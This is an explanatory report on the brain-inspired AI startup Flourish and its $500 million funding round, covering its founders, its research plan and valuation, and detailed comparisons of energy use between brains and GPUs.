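# Flourish's $500 million funding round and its plan for AI modelled on the brain

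## What Flourish is and what it plans to build

In June 2026, *Wired* reported that Flourish, a New York startup, had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The company wants to find out how the brain computes and use the answer to build Cortex AI, an AI system that keeps learning after its release and runs on about 50 watts.

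Flourish was founded in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) first brought it to public notice on 30 April 2026, citing anonymous sources. *Wired* published a longer account on 4 June, and much of the later coverage retells it, including SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) and Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). These later articles therefore describe the company's plans second-hand, and they do not always agree.

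At least two other companies use the name Flourish, and neither is building Cortex AI. One, based in Palo Alto, makes a well-being app. Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, mixes its details with those of the New York startup, listing the app maker's founding date, 2022, alongside the $500 million round. The other, Flourish Robots (2026) of San Francisco, launched a $3,555 home robot in September.

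### The founders and the team

Thomas Reardon came to neuroscience from software. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, he dropped out of the University of New Hampshire at fifteen and joined Microsoft as a teenager. There, in 1994, he started the project that became Internet Explorer. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* credits him with creating the browser. Alphabet's venture arm GV, which has invested in Flourish, says in *Computational Neuroscientist Dr. Thomas Reardon on Communication between Minds and Machines* that he helped create it.

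He later earned a PhD in computational neuroscience at Columbia University, and in 2015 he co-founded CTRL-Labs. Its wristband used electromyography, the recording of electrical activity in muscles, to turn hand gestures into computer commands. Meta bought the company in 2019 for between $500 million and $1 billion, and the technology now underlies the Meta Neural Band, which controls Meta's smart glasses. Reardon led that work before becoming a venture partner at Lux Capital, another of Flourish's investors.

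Reardon has already turned neuroscience into something a large company would buy, but this is weaker evidence that he can solve Flourish's problem than it may seem. A wristband can decode the signals that arrive at the hand without any theory of how the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, produced them. Flourish needs that kind of theory.

Rob Williams, the other founder named in most reports, belonged to Amazon's senior leadership group and worked on its voice assistant, Alexa. He pitched Flourish to Bezos by following an Amazon custom of writing a press release for a product that does not yet exist, presenting it, and asking for a yes or a no. According to i-SCOOP, Bezos said yes in December 2025, weeks after Williams had left Amazon. An article of 5 June 2026 by the business site citybiz, which Simplify reprints, contains what may be a passage from that pitch. The passage describes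 a system intended to match "the computational capacity, learning efficiency, and power budget of the human brain". Citybiz attributes these words to Bezos, but the passage continues in the company's voice: "We are building Cortex AI".

Flourish has a third co-founder, Joshua Vogelstein, according to the team page of Catalio Capital, a healthcare-focused investor in the company. He is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University and a venture partner at Catalio. Catalio's co-founder George Petrocheilos wrote in an email to citybiz that Catalio itself co-founded Flourish and that the idea came out of MICrONS, a brain-research programme of the US intelligence agencies. Joshua's brother Jacob conceived and led MICrONS before he started Catalio with Petrocheilos. An investor has reasons to call itself a founder, but this account is compatible with the story of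 the Bezos pitch. The Vogelsteins probably brought much of the science, and Reardon and Williams built a company around it. According to i-SCOOP, Jacob Vogelstein now connects the lab's brain imaging with the team that builds the models.

By the end of March 2026, i-SCOOP reported, Flourish had hired about two dozen senior neuroscientists and AI researchers and had a ten-storey building in Manhattan's West SoHo with a data centre inside. Its best-known adviser is Greg Wayne, who heads Project Astra, an AI assistant project at Google DeepMind. Chowdhry's news article on the funding, *Flourish*, lists Wayne as one of the company's recruits. According to i-SCOOP's more detailed account, he is keeping his Google job and spending a fifth of his working time on Flourish, with the agreement of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California,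 Berkeley, is also an adviser.

### Neurons, networks and language models

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires a brief electrical pulse. The pulse runs along a fibre to the cell's synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Synapses vary in strength, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

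Artificial neural networks borrow this picture and reduce it to arithmetic. Each unit in a simple network takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and roughly correspond to synaptic strengths. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1 and 0.5, its weights are 0.8 and −0.4, and b is zero. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's output is 0.6. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −0.2 and the output would be zero.

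A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets its weights through training. The weights start out random. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, then the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a model that can write and answer questions. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and the weights normally stay fixed while it runs. An LLM can use what a person has typed into the current conversation but retains none of it afterwards, a limit Flourish wants to remove.

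Most LLMs are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compares them with one another in each of many layers to determine which are relevant to each other. In the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", these comparisons let the model connect "it" with "trophy". The number of comparisons grows quickly with the length of the input. Although an LLM usually compares each token only with the ones before it, 1,000 tokens still make about half a million pairs, and every layer compares each pair many times.

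Developers run nearly all of this on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. GPUs suit neural networks because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. They also use energy moving numbers between the processor and separate memory, whereas in the brain, according to Tech Times, computation and memory are in the same place.

The Next Web lists other differences that matter to Flourish. Biological networks are sparse, so most neurons have no connection to most others. They are also asynchronous. A neuron fires only when its inputs cross a threshold, while a transformer processes every input at every step. This slightly overstates the contrast with current AI, since many recent LLMs send each token through only part of their weights, though their design is still very different from a brain's.

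### The plan

Flourish plans to start by studying brain tissue. It is equipping its own neuroscience lab with electron microscopes, which can cost millions of dollars each and show much finer structure than optical microscopes. One focus will be the cortical column, a vertical group of neurons that some researchers regard as the cortex's repeating unit of computation. The company's neuroscientists will map the connections between neurons, which is known as connectomics, and run other biological experiments. They hope to infer the rules by which neural circuits process information. Flourish's AI researchers, who work next to the neuroscientists, would then use those rules to design new AI models.

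The difficult step is getting from wiring to rules, and the founders do not claim to have solved it. According to citybiz's summary of the *Wired* article, Reardon and Williams do not really know how to build a system that matches the brain, but they believe a well-funded team of neuroscientists and AI researchers can find out.

It is also unclear whether the brain relies on one general algorithm or many specialised ones. According to Tech Times, the founders speak of the brain's "core algorithm", while Jacob Vogelstein, quoted by citybiz, speaks of "the algorithms underlying intelligence". Finding a single procedure repeated across the whole cortex would be far more valuable than finding a collection of specialised ones, and a study of one column could reveal it. Some experts doubt that any such single algorithm exists, Chowdhry reported, while supporters answer that even partial discoveries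 could cut the energy and data that AI needs.

Neuroscientists have long known about sparse connections and threshold firing, and AI researchers can already try out both without any microscopy. The lab makes sense only if the detailed wiring of the cortex contains something that these general principles leave out.

SiliconANGLE reported that, in the nearer term, Flourish plans to put a model that learns continually on consumer devices, and that it is also developing a memory system. The system is meant to let a model learn from less data. Other reports describe it as inspired by the hippocampus, a brain region central to forming new memories.

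Accounts of the timetable differ. SiliconANGLE gives five years for a breakthrough, which would mean about 2031. Chowdhry gives five to ten years for the full effort. InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026) ("ChatGPT may become obsolete"), a Ukrainian article that draws on *Wired* through another outlet, gives seven to ten years for a complete analogue of the human brain. SiliconANGLE's figure may be for a first major finding and the others for a finished system. The consumer model should come sooner by every account, but none gives a date for it.

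### New architectures, and a chip to run them

Before the funding round closed, The Next Web described Flourish as a designer of algorithms and architectures, not chips. SiliconANGLE then reported in June that the company was in talks with an unnamed chipmaker to ship a processor that can run its model.

An architecture, in this sense, is the mathematical and software design of a network: which units connect to which, what each computes and when, and how the weights change. The transformer is one architecture, and Flourish is one of several companies looking for another. SiliconANGLE mentions Cartesia AI, a startup that builds what it calls state space models, and Meta, which has adapted its JEPA architecture to robots. Liquid AI, co-founded by the MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus, took its inspiration from the brain of a tiny worm, according to Science News' *More brainlike computers could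 change AI for the better*. Intel's Loihi programme works on hardware instead, making neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of neurons.

A company can design an AI architecture without making the processor it runs on, as most AI developers do when they train their models on Nvidia's GPUs. The two reports are consistent if Flourish would supply the model and the chipmaker would supply the chip. i-SCOOP makes both statements in one article without presenting them as contradictory.

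It is unclear why the company needs a particular chip, since The Next Web listed among the approach's advantages that better architectures could run on existing and future chips, with no new manufacturing process. The talks may only be about distribution, since phones and laptops need low-power processors and a chipmaker already sells to the firms that make them. The model may also run badly on ordinary hardware. GPUs work best when multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and a network in which most units are silent at any moment gives them irregular work. If some of the brain's efficiency comes from keeping memory and computation together, software alone cannot reproduce that part on a GPU. Flourish would then depend on its partner's engineering as well as its own discoveries. The published reports do not give enough detail to decide between these explanations. In June, i-SCOOP still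 described the company as having no chip partner.

### What exists so far

Flourish has money, a building and a staff. Chowdhry reported Reardon as saying that the company has already built models capable of continual learning, and i-SCOOP mentions a prototype. Neither article gives the size of these models, the tasks they learned or how well they kept their earlier skills. The last matters most because anyone can keep training a neural network after its release, but the usual problem is that new training damages its earlier skills. Without a test of that, an outsider cannot tell whether the prototype is an advance.

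The Next Web wrote in the spring that Flourish had demonstrated no working model, benchmark or product, and Tech Times wrote on 6 June that it had not yet shown a working system to match its ambitions. Both reports are consistent with Reardon's statement, since a company can build a prototype and keep it private.

The nearest thing to public evidence is a recent paper, co-authored by Joshua Vogelstein, on a network taken from the fruit fly's brain. According to i-SCOOP's summary, the network was about ten times more efficient than a transformer. The study did not test Cortex AI or anything in the human cortex.

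News coverage from July to 6 December 2026 reported no paper, product or named partner from Flourish. This is weak evidence about a search that the company expects to take five years or more. It is somewhat stronger evidence against the consumer model, which the company described as the near-term part of its plan and for which it says it already has a prototype.

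## The $500 million round: terms, investors and price

The deal was still under negotiation when Bloomberg Law reported on it on 30 April 2026. Anonymous sources, who were not authorised to speak publicly, gave a valuation of $2.5 billion, said that Lux Capital and GV had agreed to be major investors, and warned that the terms could change. The Next Web put the target at about $500 million. On 4 June, SiliconANGLE reported the raise with the same amount and valuation. Citing *Wired*, it said that Jeff Bezos had provided about a fifth of the money and that a group including Lux, GV and Catalio had provided the rest.

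Few of these facts come from named sources. SiliconANGLE and citybiz both credit the amount and the valuation to *Wired* and quote nobody on either. The most specific statement from a named person is in an email from Catalio's George Petrocheilos to citybiz, which Simplify reprints. He wrote that Catalio co-founded Flourish and co-led its seed financing, the first money a startup raises from investors. i-SCOOP reports, without naming a source, that Bezos first committed about $50 million and nearly doubled it after other prominent investors joined. The coverage omits how the other $400 million was split, what rights the shares carry, who sits on the board and whether Flourish received all the money at once.

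Accounts differ on who led the round, meaning who negotiated the price and terms that the other investors accepted. i-SCOOP and AlleyWatch (2026) name Lux and GV, while the newsletter *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) names Bezos. Lux and GV are more likely, since Bloomberg's sources had already singled them out in April. Bezos may not even have invested the most. If Lux, GV and Catalio supplied all of the $400 million that did not come from Bezos, at least one of them invested more than he did.

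Sources also disagree on what to call the round. CryptoRank's *The Week's 10 Biggest Funding Rounds* (2026), a repost of a Crunchbase News list, calls it "initial funding", and Angel Registry (2026) calls it a seed round. De la Maza's *Flourish Raises $500M, Jeff Bezos Boosts Stake* calls it a Series G, but that label is for a company that has already raised money many times, which is hardly possible for one founded in 2025. Petrocheilos's email may refer to an earlier, smaller raise. Flourish had about two dozen senior staff and a building by the end of March, so someone was already funding it while it negotiated with the June investors.

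### What the money bought

A startup's valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares. In a hypothetical example, Flourish has 80 million shares before the round. If the $2.5 billion valuation includes the new money (a post-money valuation), the existing shares are worth $2 billion, or $25 each, and the $500 million buys 20 million new shares out of a total of 100 million. If it excludes the new money (a pre-money valuation), each share costs $31.25 and the investors get 16 million shares out of a total of 96 million.

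| | $2.5 billion is post-money | $2.5 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Value after the round | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Share bought with $500 million | 20% | 16.7% |
| Share bought with Bezos's $100 million or so | 4% | 3.3% |

StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, calls the valuation post-money. The same entry wrongly dates Flourish's founding to 2026, so its wording is not conclusive. But investors usually quote post-money valuations, so 20% is the better guess for the stake sold.

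The $2.5 billion valuation comes from multiplying the price investors paid per share by the total number of shares, rather than from an offer for the whole company. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before founders and employees receive anything. On standard terms, if Flourish never found its algorithm and a larger firm bought it for $500 million, the investors could take most or all of that sum despite owning a fifth of the company. This protection makes preferred shares worth more than the founders' ordinary shares, so valuing every share at the preferred price overstates what the company is worth.

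The round provides $100 million a year if spread evenly over the five years in which Flourish expects a breakthrough, or $50 million a year over ten years, the longest timetable in the coverage. The microscopes should not strain this budget. Ten of them, at an assumed $5 million each, would be a one-time cost of $50 million, a tenth of the round.

If Flourish employed two dozen senior researchers at $1 million each a year and rented 1,000 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each, it would spend $24 million a year on researchers and about $26 million on computing. These prices are illustrative, and the best-known AI researchers can cost far more. But at these prices, Flourish could probably pay for a serious neuroscience laboratory and a moderate amount of computing for five years.

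Flourish cannot match the largest technology companies on computing. The Next Web put the combined capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for AI infrastructure in 2026 at more than $650 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend $500 million in less than seven hours, although much of their spending is on data centres that serve customers and so isn't directly comparable to a research budget. Even so, Flourish's money will last only if a design based on the brain reduces the computing that a model needs. If Cortex AI needed training on the scale of the largest LLMs, the company would probably have to raise much more, and issuing new shares would reduce the June investors' percentage stakes.

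### The investors' ties to the company

Reardon was a venture partner at Lux when it agreed to back him. Venture partners are typically outside experts who work with an investment firm but are not full members of it. Lux Capital's *Announcing Thomas Reardon as Lux's Newest Venture Partner* lists his duties, which include finding investments, sitting on boards and building new companies through a programme called Lux Labs. Starting Flourish fits that description, although the coverage does not describe it as a Lux Labs company. Lux's team page, *Meet the people behind lux*, lists him as a venture partner beside news items that run to 21 May 2026, three weeks after Bloomberg reported that Lux had agreed to invest.

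Catalio has even closer ties to Flourish, since its venture partner Joshua Vogelstein co-founded the company. Joshua's brother Jacob is on Catalio's investment committee, according to Jacob's profile at Catalio Capital. That committee normally approves the firm's investments, but whether Jacob voted on Flourish is not public.

The other two publicly named investors also had earlier connections to the founders. Bezos had founded the company where Rob Williams was a senior executive, and GV had co-led the first large investment in CTRL-Labs with Lux. GV's parent, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, where Flourish's adviser Greg Wayne works.

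Such connections are common in venture capital because a firm that waits until a company is established and seeking money has to compete to invest in it. A firm that has ties to scientists and former founders hears about ideas early and can buy shares while they are cheap. The scientists get money and help with hiring before they have anything to sell. Lux Capital's *Thomas Reardon*, a page of profiles, describes Ian Peikon, another venture partner, as co-founder and chief scientific officer of Cajal Neuroscience, which Lux incubated. It also describes Robert Paull, who co-founded Lux, as both the founding chief executive of Kala Pharmaceuticals and the manager of Lux's investment in it.

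Catalio Capital Management usually works this way. In a 2025 press release, it announced two new immunology companies, Rhapsogen and TBD Pharma, each co-founded by one of its venture partners.

This weakens the price as an outside judgement of Flourish, though none of it is improper. An investor that already owns part of a company has a reason to accept a high price for new shares, because that price also raises the recorded value of its old ones. For example, if a seed investor owned 10% of Flourish before June and put another $20 million into the new round, raising the pre-money valuation from $2 billion to $2.5 billion would add $50 million to the recorded value of its old stake. Its new money would buy about 0.67% of the company instead of 0.8%, a much smaller loss. Venture firms report these paper gains to their own backers, often while raising their next fund.

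The price still carries some information, since the investors could lose their money. Lux and GV have watched Reardon run a company, so they know more about him than an outsider could learn from a pitch, but they had no comparable chance to see whether anyone can turn cortical wiring into a better AI model. The investors may also have influenced one another. If i-SCOOP's account is right, Bezos nearly doubled his commitment partly because others had joined, so his second $50 million is weak evidence that he assessed the company afresh. A later round led by an investor with no earlier stake or relationship would be a better test.

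### Paying $2.5 billion before there is a product

The Next Web exaggerated when it wrote that the valuation put Flourish level with companies that have thousands of business customers and billions in revenue. In the same week, according to the Crunchbase list, the database company Supabase also raised $500 million, at a valuation of $10.5 billion. Supabase's investors got 4.8% of the company, while Flourish's got about 20%. Investors took roughly four times as much of Flourish for the same sum because it had nothing to sell.

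Flourish's investors paid mainly because of Reardon's record. Fortune (2019) reported in August that CTRL-Labs had raised more than $67 million and was seeking more. Meta bought it the same year for somewhere between seven and fifteen times that amount. CTRL-Labs' investors owned only part of the company, so their return was smaller, but probably still very good. Lux's co-founder Josh Wolfe had backed CTRL-Labs heavily, and Reardon told Fortune that Wolfe kept having to remind him how big it could become.

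Flourish's valuation, however, is two and a half to five times what Meta paid for CTRL-Labs, so repeating Reardon's greatest commercial success would not earn the June investors a profit. If Flourish sold for $1 billion, their 20% would be worth $200 million, and they could recover their $500 million only if they held preferred shares.

Venture investors accept such odds because one very large success can pay for many failures. How likely the success has to be depends on its size. Let V be the company's value in billions of dollars if the plan works, G the factor by which investors want their money to grow, and k the fraction of their stake that remains after later rounds. If failure leaves nothing, the investment is worth making when the chance of success p is at least

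p = 2.5 × G / (V × k)

A return of 20% a year for five years multiplies money by about 2.5, so G is 2.5. Flourish will probably need more capital, which could reduce k to one half. With these values, Flourish would need about a 12% chance of success if success made it worth $100 billion, or about 62% if success made it worth $20 billion.

Energy savings alone might produce the smaller payoff. The Next Web estimated that halving the energy used for inference would save a large cloud company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If four such companies each saved $500 million and paid half of that to Flourish, it would collect $1 billion a year, and a generous price of twenty times revenue would make it worth $20 billion. To be worth $100 billion, Flourish would need to offer more, such as technology that let customers avoid building data centres. Even one per cent of the four companies' planned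 spending for 2026 is $6.5 billion. A model that learned continually might also attract customers who cared little about electricity.

These estimates are somewhat harsh, since if Flourish failed, it could still sell its partial discoveries, or another company could buy it for its staff. Preferred shares would protect the investors further. Even so, a modest improvement in energy use makes the price hard to justify. The price depends on a large breakthrough, and Flourish has published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether the chance of one is nearer one in eight or one in a thousand.

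### Flourish beside other AI financings

The round was not exceptional by the standards of 2026. US companies raised $412.7 billion in venture capital between January and June, more than in any previous full year, according to PitchBook and National Venture Capital Association data reported by Axios (2026). Rounds of $100 million or more made up over 81% of that total. Flourish's $500 million was about 0.12% of it, and two other US companies raised the same amount in the same week.

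Bezos also leads a much larger AI project, Prometheus, with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj. It aims to use AI to change how companies design and make physical goods such as jet engines. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reported on 11 June that the company had raised $12 billion, 24 times as much as Flourish, and that Bezos had been the largest backer of its previous round, of $6.2 billion. His investment in Flourish looks secondary by comparison. Prometheus also attracted JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, while Flourish's named investors include no large financial institutions of this kind.

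Generalist AI, which makes AI models for robots, is closer in size to Flourish. StrictlyVC reported in June that the company had raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation, with Bezos's investment firm among the backers.

The most useful comparison is Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported that the lab had raised $1 billion at four times its January valuation. The $6 billion valuation implies that the lab was worth about $1.5 billion in January.

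| Company | Month in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | June | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| Generalist AI | June | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| Prometheus | June | $12 billion | $41 billion | 29% |
| Flapping Airplanes | October | $1 billion | $6 billion | 17% |

Flourish's price was therefore in line with what investors were paying for young AI companies, and by October it looked low beside that of Flapping Airplanes. But Lux also led the Flapping Airplanes round, with the venture firm Index, so the higher price partly reflects the judgment of a firm that had already backed Flourish. By investing in both companies, Lux was funding more than one approach to AI that needs less data and computing.

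## Power use in brains and in AI hardware

Flourish bases its power target on the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. According to a company figure reported by SiliconANGLE, a server GPU uses about 30 times as much, or 600 watts. Flourish hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. At 50 watts, Cortex AI would use a twelfth as much power as the GPU.

Both figures are about right. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a slightly lower estimate for the brain, about 15 watts, and Nvidia's H100, a common server GPU, is rated at 700 watts. But a watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, so a figure in watts does not show how much energy a task takes. A full bus burns more fuel per kilometre than a car but less per passenger, and a GPU, like a bus, often serves many people at once.

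Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured this effect on a B300, a newer Nvidia GPU, running a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. With one user, the GPU drew 461 watts, 23 times the brain's power, and used 0.99 joules per token. With sixteen users, it drew 869 watts, 43 times the brain's power, but used 0.35 joules per token, about two-thirds less.

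### Energy per word

A 20-watt brain uses 8 joules per word when a person speaks at an ordinary 2.5 words per second. The equivalent figure for an LLM is its hardware's power draw divided by the tokens it produces per second, multiplied by about 1.33 tokens per English word.

For *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested models on a server with eight H100s. With a single user, the server drew 1.7 to 3.2 kilowatts and produced 71 to 190 tokens a second, depending on the model. It used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, which is more energy per word than the brain uses. On average, the server used 6.6 times as much energy per token with one user as it did when busy.

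*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a single B200 GPU. The model used 0.151 joules per token when the GPU handled up to 512 chats at once. When the model reasoned at length about graduate-level science questions, the longer texts took up more of the GPU's memory, so the GPU could handle only 128 questions at once and the energy per token doubled.

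| | Energy per token | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, speaking | – | 8 J |
| Eight H100s, one user | 9.8–33 J | 13–44 J |
| One B200, up to 512 chats | 0.151 J | 0.20 J |
| One B200, up to 128 reasoning tasks | 0.312 J | 0.42 J |

The B200 figures cover only the GPU. Yang and Armour cite Google measurements in which serving AI took about 1.7 times as much energy as the active chips alone, once host computers, idle machines and cooling were included. With this overhead, a chat would take about 0.34 joules per word, less than a twentieth of the brain's 8 joules.

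The comparison is somewhat unfair to the brain. A speaker's brain also sees, hears and keeps the body upright, and it would use nearly as much energy if the person were silent. Reasoning models use more energy because they write thousands of words before they answer. Qwen 3 32B used 2,192 joules per graduate-level science question, compared with 95 per chat reply. But a brain uses that much energy in under two minutes, and few people could answer such a question that fast.

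### Energy for learning

A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Developers rarely publish how much energy they use to train their leading models, but the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough estimate.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy used by one 16-bit operation on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At that rate, the arithmetic alone in a large run of 10²⁶ operations would use 7 × 10¹³ joules, or about 19,000 megawatt-hours. For a fuller estimate, we can assume that an H100 drawing 700 watts performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of its maximum. Each operation would then use 1.75 picojoules, and the run would use about 49,000 megawatt-hours before cooling. This total is 14,000 times the energy the brain uses in 20 years.

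Newer chips that calculate with 8-bit numbers would reduce this. Based on Manohararajah and Thangarasa's circuit measurements, 8-bit arithmetic uses about 0.12 picojoules per operation, so the arithmetic for the same run would use 3,400 megawatt-hours. That is still nearly 1,000 times the brain's total, and it counts only the arithmetic. The Next Web's claim that brains are thousands of times more efficient than AI is reasonable for training but wrong for producing text.

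However, a developer trains a model once and can copy it any number of times. If 10 million people used the model in this example, each person's share of the 49,000 megawatt-hours would be 4.9 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in ten days. The brain also starts with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours don't include that process.

Flourish may not be able to spread the energy used in training across many users in this way. If its model learns continually on each owner's device, every copy learns something different and uses energy to do so. Reducing the energy used in training would then matter more than reducing the energy used to generate text. The brain learns with less energy partly because it needs less data. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than an LLM is trained on.

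### What a computer can already do on 50 watts

Language models already run on much less than 50 watts. *MNN-AECS* (2025) tested one with 1.5 billion parameters on a Xiaomi phone. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues ran a 500-million-parameter model at 13 to 15 tokens a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that draws at most 15 watts.

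A laptop can run a larger model. In an illustrative case, the model has 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, so its weights fill 4 gigabytes. The laptop has to read all the weights from memory for each token, so if it reads 100 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 25 tokens a second. At that speed, a laptop drawing 50 watts uses 2 joules per token, or 2.7 joules per word.

Cortex AI is therefore best judged by what it can do at 50 watts. If it only produced words at the speed of human speech, it would use 20 joules per word, a hundred times as much as the B200 uses when handling 512 chats. To justify its power use, it would have to work much faster or do things that current models cannot.

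The result would also depend on the model chosen for comparison. Yang and Armour ran 86 open models through seven benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. On the same type of GPU, Granite-4.2-30b in reasoning mode averaged 77.6 points and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning averaged 79.5 points and used 49 watt-hours. This 27-fold difference is more than twice the twelvefold cut that Flourish wants. Cortex AI could therefore appear to save a lot of energy when compared with an inefficient model, even if neuroscience contributed nothing to the saving. The tenfold efficiency gain reported for the network based on a fly's brain may also depend on the model used for comparison.

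### Where a GPU's energy goes

To produce a token, a GPU fetches the model's weights from memory, multiplies them by numbers that represent the text, and adds up the results. The arithmetic takes much less energy than the fetching. On an A100, according to Karfakis and colleagues, fetching one byte from the main memory takes about 105 picojoules. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so fetching it uses 210 picojoules. Using it once requires a multiplication and an addition, which together use 1.4 picojoules, or 1/150 as much.

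For a model with 8 billion such weights, fetching them all takes about 1.7 joules and the arithmetic takes about 0.01 joules. If 64 people use the model at once, the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it 64 times, which cuts the fetching energy per person to 0.03 joules. This technique, called batching, explains most of the difference between the one-user and many-user figures.

Batching does not reduce the amount of data the GPU has to read for each conversation's history. A transformer stores numbers for every earlier token and reads them back whenever it produces a new one. In the B300 test, the weights took up about 2 gigabytes, and each user's 16,000-token conversation took up another 1.9. With sixteen users, the GPU read about 32 gigabytes to produce one token for each of them, including 30 gigabytes of conversation history.

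A GPU also uses energy while it waits. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that an idle A100 or H100 draws about 20% of its rated power. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), this constant draw accounted for 24% to 46% of the energy GPUs used while serving requests. Software causes some of the waiting. In tests reported in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), the GPU was running a program less than half the time when generating about 1,000 tokens, because it waited for the main processor to launch each step.

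Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, combined these costs in one formula:

energy per token = c + α × (weights read ÷ number of users) + β × (history read per user) + P × time per token

Each model and hardware setup has its own measured values for the constants c, α, β and P. On workloads not used to set the constants, the formula's predictions were within 3.73% of the measured energy.

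Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that arithmetic took less than 0.3% of the B300's energy, even with sixteen users. They work for Exstill, which is designing a rival chip, and they chose a very small model, where overheads matter most. They also acknowledge that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap between the GPU and their design. Still, the A100 figures support their main point that data movement and waiting use much more energy than arithmetic when few people share a chip.

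The rest of the energy goes to equipment around the GPU. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* lists storage, networking, backup power and cooling among a data centre's uses of electricity. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, which fans or pumps have to remove. By Google's figures, for every joule the active chips use, another 0.7 joules are used elsewhere.

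### How brains save energy

*Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* reports that neurons in the cortex fire about once a second on average, and that producing these pulses takes more than half of the brain's energy. Each pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so only about one cortical neuron in a thousand is firing at any instant.

Neurons fire only at a threshold, which engineers call event-driven computation. This also saves work in the neurons they connect to, which have no signal to process from a neuron that does not fire. A camera that worked this way would output only the pixels that had changed, while an ordinary video system processes every pixel of every frame.

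The brain also avoids fetching weights, because each synapse stores the strength it applies to signals. An A100 that worked this way would use the 1.4 picojoules for arithmetic but not the 210 for fetching.

*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, and *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* notes that only a fraction of the cortex's power goes to computation. Brains and GPUs both use more energy to move information than to process it, and the brain limits this energy use by sending few signals.

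The brain's efficiency advantage per operation depends on what counts as an operation. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate that the brain's synapses do the equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second on 15 watts. At that rate, each operation would use 0.00015 picojoules, about 4,700 times less than on an A100. If an operation is instead one signal arriving at a synapse, and 100 trillion synapses each receive one signal a second, each operation would use 0.15 picojoules, only about five times less than on an A100. Comparing whole tasks is more reliable, because the brain's apparent advantage per operation changes a thousandfold with the definition.

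### What software can save without new chips

Software can already capture some of these savings on ordinary GPUs, and batching saves the most. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that processing 64 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47 on one H100. But a personal device usually has one user, so Flourish's planned consumer model could not rely on batching.

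Speculative decoding can save energy even with a single user. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading its weights once can yield several tokens. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) found that this saved 18% to 69% of the energy on 10 of 11 models under a limit of 25 milliseconds per token.

Storing weights in fewer bits also means there is less data to move. Yang and Armour found that going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut energy use by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. This saving depends on batching too. With only 8 to 16 requests at a time, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used a median of 30% more energy, partly because converting numbers between formats takes extra work.

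The closest software equivalent of the brain's sparse activity is a mixture-of-experts model, an LLM that uses only some of its weights for each token. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen 3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token with a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. The sparse model used 3.56 times less energy per token. This is only about a third of the saving one might expect on the GPU from using about a tenth as many weights. Sparsity at the level of single neurons would be even harder for a GPU to exploit.

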